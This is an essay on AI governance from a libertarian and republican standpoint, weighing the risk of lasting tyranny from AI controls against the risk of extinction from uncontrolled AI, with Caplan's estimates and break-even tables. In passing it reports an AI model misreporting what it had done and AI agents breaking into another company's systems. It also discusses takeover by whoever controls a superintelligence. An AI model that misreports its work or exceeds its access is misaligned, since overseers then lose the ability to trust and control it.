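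### A kind master

After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Michael gloated that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command". The serious argument behind his remark is that voters can remove a president, but nobody outside Anthropic elected its directors. Yascha Mounk, the political scientist who interviewed Ball, sympathises with Anthropic in this dispute but thinks the underlying dilemma may have no good answer. He doesn't want the government to have tools for mass surveillance, or a few private individuals to control technology that might break into nuclear weapons systems.

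The republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the American party, explains why both prospects are disturbing. In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power. Suppose a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave is still not free, because the master could change his mind and the slave must keep him pleased. Pettit applies the same test to governments, employers and husbands.

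Libertarians can't easily dismiss the republican view of freedom, because Hayek also described freedom as independence from another person's arbitrary will. He worried less about companies because their customers can usually go elsewhere. But people at risk from a training run may never have been customers, and they can't go elsewhere. On the republican view, a frontier developer that could endanger everyone already has arbitrary power over them, even if it always decides responsibly. Likewise, Americans whose protection from surveillance depends on a clause in Anthropic's contract are relying on the company's goodwill.

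A satellite network has already given one man this sort of power in a war. In 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He refused, saying he did not want to take part in a major act of war. He may have been right, but neither Ukraine's voters nor America's had any say in the decision.

Libertarians can reply that private power is still much weaker than the state's. No AI company has an army or can put anyone in prison, and Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving a letter from the commerce secretary. This reply is strong for now, but it becomes weaker as models improve, because a developer with the only superintelligence might no longer need to obey the government, and its power could become permanent.

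Civic republicans would answer both dangers with laws that bind companies and officials alike and that the people affected can contest. Under this test, an order that arrives without warning or explanation is arbitrary even if it prevents a disaster, while a published cap on training compute with a right of appeal need not be. Some philosophers object that nobody can remove every possibility of arbitrary interference, since the police and courts that prevent it could themselves interfere arbitrarily. They think it makes more sense to ask how likely abuse is. Even by that more modest standard, a government should accept restraints that make abuse harder.

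### Restraints with a record

Hayek's first safeguard was general rules, which leave officials few favours to distribute. American aviation is a rough comparison. In 1978, Congress began to end the Civil Aeronautics Board's case-by-case control of routes and fares but kept the safety standards that every airline must meet. New airlines soon entered, fares fell, and flying kept getting safer. A law on AI could likewise set requirements for every large training run without letting officials choose which companies may compete.

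The Anthropic litigation is a fair test of whether narrowing a law's scope limits how a government can use it, because both courts considered largely the same events. A law limited to adversaries protected the company, but one covering any person did not. The courts had different judges, so the wording may not fully explain why the rulings differed. Still, a legislature that wants to stop the training of superintelligence would be wise to name that activity and avoid phrases such as "national security risk".

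Courts have sometimes restrained governments even in wartime. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back the same day. But in 1944, the same court had upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Judges are worst at restraining governments when they hear only the government's side, in secret. From 1979 to 2012, the court that oversees intelligence surveillance approved more than 33,000 applications and refused about a dozen, although it made the government change some of the others. In California, by contrast, Anthropic could dispute Michael's memorandum because its lawyers had seen it.

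In 1798, Congress passed the Sedition Act, which made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, and the Alien Enemies Act, which let the president detain or deport citizens of hostile countries. The Sedition Act expired in 1801 as scheduled, but the Alien Enemies Act had no expiry date, and the Trump administration used it to deport Venezuelans in 2025. But expiry dates often fail because renewal becomes routine. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 must be renewed every year, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

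Expiry dates seem to work best when the public knows what a law allows. After 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress repeatedly renewed the provision that the agency relied on. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about the programme. Two years later, an appeals court ruled the programme illegal, the provision expired, and Congress replaced it with a law that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date forced Congress to vote again after the leak had given its members a reason to vote differently. An AI law should therefore set an expiry date for its monitoring powers and require published figures on inspections, orders and refusals.

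The state's own projects are the hardest to restrain, but governments have accepted such limits before. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into military sites, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile under their supervision in 2023. Russia said it had finished in 2017, yet the British government concluded that Russian agents used a nerve agent in England in 2018. In 1992, the US Congress let states fine federal facilities, including nuclear weapons plants, for breaking hazardous waste laws. New Mexico used this power against the Department of Energy after a radiation leak at an underground waste store, and won $74 million for roads, water and other projects.

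A similar law for AI would let an agency outside the Pentagon inspect military data centres and stop a training run there. Congress could deal with surveillance more simply by requiring a warrant before the government buys Americans' personal data. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

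## Is lasting tyranny or uncontrolled AI the greater danger?

Some critics of limits on AI grant that superintelligence may be dangerous but fear that the power needed to stop it everywhere would be worse, because it could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. A company that the Pentagon treats unfairly can sue, and Americans who dislike the result can vote or move abroad, but nobody could move away from a worldwide authority. Lock-in is the usual term for a political order, good or bad, becoming practically impossible to change.

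### Why totalitarian states have ended

Bryan Caplan set out this fear in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked why the totalitarian states of the twentieth century had not lasted longer, and answered that new leaders changed them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev began modest reforms that grew beyond his control. Economic failure doesn't explain the change, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when life was comparatively good.

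Caplan thinks new leaders moderated their policies largely because freer countries existed beside them. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by cutting off contact with other countries, as North Korea has done, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas and falls behind rivals who may one day overthrow it. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma because there would be no other countries, so it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anybody.

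Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from tyranny better than separate countries do. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin democratically but would have at least a modest chance of turning totalitarian later, with no free country left outside it. The Cato Institute similarly argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Caplan especially feared that exaggerated predictions of doom would give countries a reason to unite.

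Caplan put at 5% the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that this is guesswork, but the figures help to show how much a treaty on AI would have to achieve. Suppose a treaty raised the chance of a single world state by five percentage points. It would then add about 1.2 points to the chance of lasting tyranny (5% of the difference between 25% and 0.1%). If such a tyranny were as bad as extinction, the treaty would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.2 points. A treaty could easily do this if the risk is 10%, but not if it is 0.38%, the forecasters' figure for extinction from AI by 2100.

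Caplan's chapter accepts that if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". But he doubts most claims of that kind, because many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be less bad than the cure. In a 2008 post for Econlib, he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over world tyranny, and that of all the dangers in the book, including AI, only nuclear war gave him pause.

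### From a pause to a police state

In 2023, the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Nora Belrose applied a similar argument to proposals for pausing AI. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Even a pause meant to be short could last. Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power in 2011, for example, became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power altogether. Nobody can yet prove that an advanced AI is safe, so a pause that lasts until someone does might never end.

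Barnett thinks a long pause would become steadily harder to enforce as training got cheaper. A country that broke the pause might also become richer than the rest of the world combined. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a tax haven gains much less by cheating than such a country would. He concludes that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a world government with a police state, which might first have to conquer the countries that refused to join. The damage could outlast the pause. Decades after reunification, people in eastern Germany were still more likely than other Germans to vote for socialist politicians.

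One reader objected that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting totalitarianism. Barnett answered that the pause would either fail or lead to tyranny, and that both outcomes count against it. But a pause that failed after fifteen years, without a police state, would still have given researchers fifteen years. His argument is therefore much stronger against a halt that must last decades, as MIRI's might, than against one that governments would abandon when its burdens became too great.

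Belrose thinks a worldwide pause is unlikely to happen and would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny if it did. She also worries that capabilities could leap ahead of safety research as soon as a pause ended. If chips kept improving at the historical rate, with performance per dollar doubling every two and a half years, developers would get 16 times as much computing for their money after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. MIRI's treaty would avoid much of this by banning work on better AI chips, but only by coercing more people. Belrose's argument that safety researchers need advanced models to study still has force. Her claim that alignment was going well is less convincing now, since OpenAI cancelled a much more capable model in 2026 partly because the model misreported what it had done.

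### Peter Thiel and the one-world state

Peter Thiel, a billionaire who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has brought the fear of world tyranny to a much larger audience, in religious terms. In Christian prophecy, the Antichrist is a figure who deceives the world shortly before its end. Thiel told the Hoover Institution (2024) that novels from the early 1900s never properly explained how such a person could take over, but that since the invention of nuclear weapons, he could do it by frightening people with Armageddon and offering "peace and safety" in return for total power. Thiel believes people worry too little about a one-world state because its supporters present it as the cure for everything else people fear. He said such a state would have to monitor "every keystroke everywhere" to stop AI.

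Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" in lectures the following year, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). He described himself there as a classical liberal who departed from orthodoxy only in his fear of the Antichrist, though he also complained about "lame libertarian abstractions". In July 2026 he and Sam Wolfe published an essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", in the religious journal First Things. It portrays the Antichrist as a kindly administrator who talks about ethics and global coordination, according to Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (2026). Thiel thinks safety campaigners are unknowingly building institutions that a tyrant could later use, but he does not accuse them of evil intentions.

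Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments, and that nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with someone who regards it as the work of the Antichrist. But a person with a financial interest can still be right. Thiel's argument is weak for another reason. He told the Hoover Institution that people should be far more worried about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody is worried about it. Neglect is a good reason to study a danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. Thiel also exaggerates what his opponents ask for. Yudkowsky wants a treaty between existing countries, and MIRI's draft would at first leave ordinary computers alone. Monitoring every keystroke fairly describes only what might follow if training became cheap enough to do at home.

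### What ends a tyranny, and what might not

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse parts of their treaty, such as the central control of chips and monitoring of researchers. But they think the present course carries far more risk of authoritarianism. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, and nobody would have much chance of removing them.

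Caplan's account of why tyrannies end gives this reply some support. A ruler who commanded a superintelligence would need few human officials who might lose faith, and the machine would not grow old. Rival countries might be unable to keep up. The treaty would do none of this. It would leave in place about 200 countries with very different governments, and on Caplan's figures the number of countries affects the risk of lasting tyranny more than any other factor he considered.

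However, Caplan also thought it highly implausible that the first country with a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subjugate the others. If leading developers stay within a few months of one another, as they are now, he may be right, and developing AI without a halt would lead to less tyranny than MIRI expects. But if AI began to improve itself very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough to subjugate other countries. MIRI's plan may also only postpone the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues list a single, globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt. They suggest that world leaders could insist on solving the problem of concentrated power first, but nobody has a solution yet.

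In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers the fear of tyranny with the history of nuclear weapons. Some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting them, but governments slowed their spread for decades without the International Atomic Energy Agency giving ordinary people daily orders. Barnett draws a different lesson from the same period. Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, famous for opposing the First World War, favoured threatening Moscow with war unless it accepted a world government. Russell later changed his mind, and the world avoided nuclear war without such a government.

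These lessons are compatible. Treaties and inspections achieved a great deal, and people who thought only extreme measures could save the world were wrong, unless the world was just lucky. But the precedent supports limits on large data centres better than limits on home computers.

### When control is worth the risk

Some libertarians distrust governments as much as ever but support limits on AI because they expect regulation to slow development, an effect they normally dislike, and give researchers more time. They do not expect officials to make AI safe. If AI is very likely to kill everyone, a government could make matters worse nine times out of ten and still be worth asking for help, because in most of those cases AI would have killed everyone anyway.

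In 2023, one of these libertarians published a numerical example of someone who should nevertheless refuse government intervention. This person expects superintelligence in ten years if governments do nothing, with a 90% chance that it is misaligned and destroys humanity and a 10% chance of a good future. They expect it to take twenty years if governments intervene, and think the extra time would raise the chance of avoiding misaligned AI from 10% to 20%. But they also expect three-quarters of the futures in which humanity survives to be authoritarian dystopias, so intervention would cut the chance of a good future from 10% to 5%.

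The example is easy to turn into a general rule. Let *g* be the chance of a good future without control, and *a* the chance that control avoids misaligned AI. Let *d* be the share of those surviving futures that are dystopias. If a good future is worth 1, extinction 0 and a dystopia *v*, control is worthwhile when

*a*(1 − *d* + *dv*) > *g*,

and the two choices are equally good when

*d* = (1 − *g*/*a*) / (1 − *v*).

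Control breaks even if half of the surviving futures are dystopias, given the original chances of 10% and 20% and assuming dystopias are worth nothing. If the share stays at three-quarters, control breaks even when a dystopia is worth a third as much as a good future, because the 15% of futures that are dystopias are then worth as much as another 5% that are good. The table shows the break-even share when only one assumption changes.

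| Assumption | Control is worthwhile if the dystopia share is below |
|---|---|
| Original example, with dystopias worth nothing | 50% |
| Uncontrolled AI turns out well only 1% of the time | 95% |
| Uncontrolled AI turns out well 15% of the time | 25% |
| Control avoids misaligned AI 40% of the time | 75% |
| Half of the good futures without control are really tyrannies | 75% |
| A dystopia is worth a third of a good future | 75% |
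| A dystopia is as bad as a good future is good | 25% |

The fifth row shows MIRI's reply. The original example assumes that whoever controls an obedient superintelligence will use it well. If they instead set up a tyranny half the time, doing nothing leads to a good future in only 5% of cases, the same as control does.

The value of a dystopia is partly a moral question. Even in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, which killed a larger share of its people than any other totalitarian regime, about three-quarters of the population survived, and the country later had a chance to recover. Caplan nevertheless wonders whether totalitarianism that lasted for ever would be worse than extinction. A few people also question whether extinction should be given a value of zero. Robin Hanson thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone soon, but he would also place a high value on a successful civilisation of AIs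 without humans. If such a civilisation were worth half as much as a good human future, control in the original example would be worthwhile only if fewer than 25% of the surviving futures were dystopias.

The answer depends most on how dangerous uncontrolled AI is. If control cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 3%, it is worthwhile only if fewer than about 7% of the surviving futures are dystopias. At a risk of 0.38%, even a treaty that removed the risk completely would be a mistake if it brought more than a 0.38% chance of a worthless tyranny. Two libertarians who distrust the state equally can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Libertarians who ask for regulation therefore tend to be unusually pessimistic about AI, because only a very high estimate of the danger could overcome their dislike of government.

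### Soft numbers

Estimates of the danger vary widely. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, and Amodei has given figures between 10% and 25%. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a journalist he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others for something broader, and several predate every model now in use.

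In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Kraus found that the book's case depends on three unsettled questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what people will do before one exists. For example, developers might use weaker AI to help align stronger AI, or the public might become alarmed and demand stricter laws. If the pessimistic answer to each question has a 50% chance of being right, and all three must be right for everyone to die, the risk is 12.5%. At 90% each it is 73%, and at 20% each it is 0.8%. Fairly ordinary disagreements about each question can therefore lead to estimates of the overall risk that differ by a factor of about ninety.

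Some libertarians think the argument that AI will cause human extinction fails, so there is no need to estimate the probability. Reason's review of the same book says the book's definition of intelligence assumes the conclusion by including both predicting the world and steering it, although an economist can understand a market without controlling it. The review also argues that societies and markets are too complex for even a superintelligence to steer reliably, and that markets already predict and steer without having destroyed anyone. It calls the book's proposed ban "astoundingly casual authoritarianism".

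The distinction between predicting and steering is sound, but developers now sell AI that does both. The review says that language models cannot act in the world and that engineers use traditional, understandable methods to build the parts that let AI agents pursue goals. But later that year, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which nobody had designed them to do. The argument from complexity is better because it gives a reason to doubt that an AI could run the world according to a plan. It is less reassuring about extinction, because causing a disaster requires much less foresight than running an economy, and a virus can kill millions of people without predicting anything.

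A more cautious libertarian might say that estimates this uncertain can never justify force. The best reply comes from Caplan, himself a critic of state power. He argues that people often have to compare something they can measure well with something they can't, and that refusing to put a number on a danger doesn't make it smaller. His own 5% estimate for world tyranny is as uncertain as any estimate of the danger from AI, so anyone who rejects uncertain estimates has to give up the argument from tyranny as well as the argument from extinction.

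A libertarian can still presume against force, because the state would be coercing particular people now to prevent something that may never happen. A sensible compromise is to ask whether a measure would be worthwhile across the range of estimates informed people hold. A worldwide halt lasting decades fails this test, because the answer changes with almost every line of the table. A duty to report dangerous tests passes much more easily, because it would add so little to the chance of tyranny that it would be worthwhile even if it prevented only a few disasters.

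### Who has to prove what

Like Thierer, Belrose puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a moratorium, because governments allow most new technologies without one. Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but wants strong evidence before anyone takes a step towards one. In 2023 he found the evidence too abstract. Both would presumably accept that the burden can be met, so the dispute is about how much evidence is enough.

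Governments can avoid a decision on AI rules by setting too high a standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn that such a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some kinds of risk, and they compare today's demands for evidence with those that tobacco and fossil fuel companies made in earlier decades. The companies that know most about a danger may have the least reason to publish what they know. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to help people find and study the risks. This fits the libertarian position better than it may appear, because a law that forces developers to disclose their results produces the evidence that a libertarian would want before agreeing to stricter rules.

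The burden also depends on which mistake people could correct. Nobody can reverse extinction. People could end an unnecessary halt, although the leap in computing power that Belrose describes might make ending it dangerous. World tyranny falls between the two. If a tyranny had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would last a century on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly chance of collapse below 0.07%. No totalitarian state has come close to such stability, but none has had the kinds of invention that Caplan feared, such as brain scans to find secret sceptics or drugs to keep its leader alive. He was less worried about better surveillance, since the Soviet Union after Stalin had already kept its people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year.

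A halt could also do harm without leading to tyranny, because about 60 million people die every year and superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. The case for haste is strongest if a good superintelligence would end nearly all death at once. A ten-year delay would then lose up to 600 million lives, but only if the AI would have been good. In the original example, the chance of a good AI is 10%, so the expected loss is 60 million lives, while cutting the risk of extinction from 90% to 80% saves an expected 800 million. For someone who thinks control would cut the risk from 10% to 3%, the expected loss is 540 million lives and the expected saving is 560 million, which are nearly equal.

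These sums count only people alive today. Bostrom once calculated that if all possible future people count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Barnett rejects several assumptions behind this, including that replacing everyone now alive with other people would be no loss. He also points out that a halt kept up for centuries might become permanent, as people came to see a lack of progress as natural, and that some other disaster could eventually kill them. Thiel expects a faster decline, in which a society without growth becomes nastier and more totalitarian because people can get richer only at one another's expense.

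### Coercion under disagreement

No calculation will persuade everyone, and states would have to coerce people who reasonably believe that the danger is small. Philosophers disagree about when this is legitimate. John Rawls thought a state may use its power only under a constitution whose basic terms all reasonable citizens could accept, so many laws can be legitimate even if some citizens oppose them. Gerald Gaus, who was closer to classical liberalism, thought every reasonable person subject to a coercive law must have sufficient reason to accept that law. Under his test, a ban could be illegitimate if a developer had good grounds for thinking its model safe.

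Gaus's test treats the absence of a law as the default. It therefore gives a veto to the developer who would rather have no law, but none to a neighbour with equally good grounds for thinking that the model could kill her. Someone's judgement is overridden whether the state forbids the training run, which overrides the developer's, or allows it, which lets the developer override the neighbour's. Jeremy Waldron's view fits this situation better. He holds that people who disagree but need a common decision should vote, because voting gives each person's judgement equal weight.

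Voting can make a national law on AI legitimate in this sense, especially if courts can review how officials apply it and a later parliament can repeal it. A worldwide ban is harder to defend. The United States and China alone would run MIRI's treaty at first, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Most countries would have no say in rules that others might enforce against them with missiles. But nobody has voted to build superintelligence either, and the few people who decide to build it would be choosing for everyone.

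In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky remarks that most people seem to think superintelligence is a terrible idea. American polls from 2025 largely agree with him:

- In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation.
- Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible.
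- In a Pew Research Center survey, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far.

The first poll came from an organisation that campaigns for a ban, but the other two point in the same direction. The three polls are good evidence that Americans would accept some coercion of AI developers, but much weaker evidence of support for a worldwide halt. People who support safety rules in general may not support banning research or bombing a foreign data centre, and Americans are only about 4% of the people a worldwide ban would bind.
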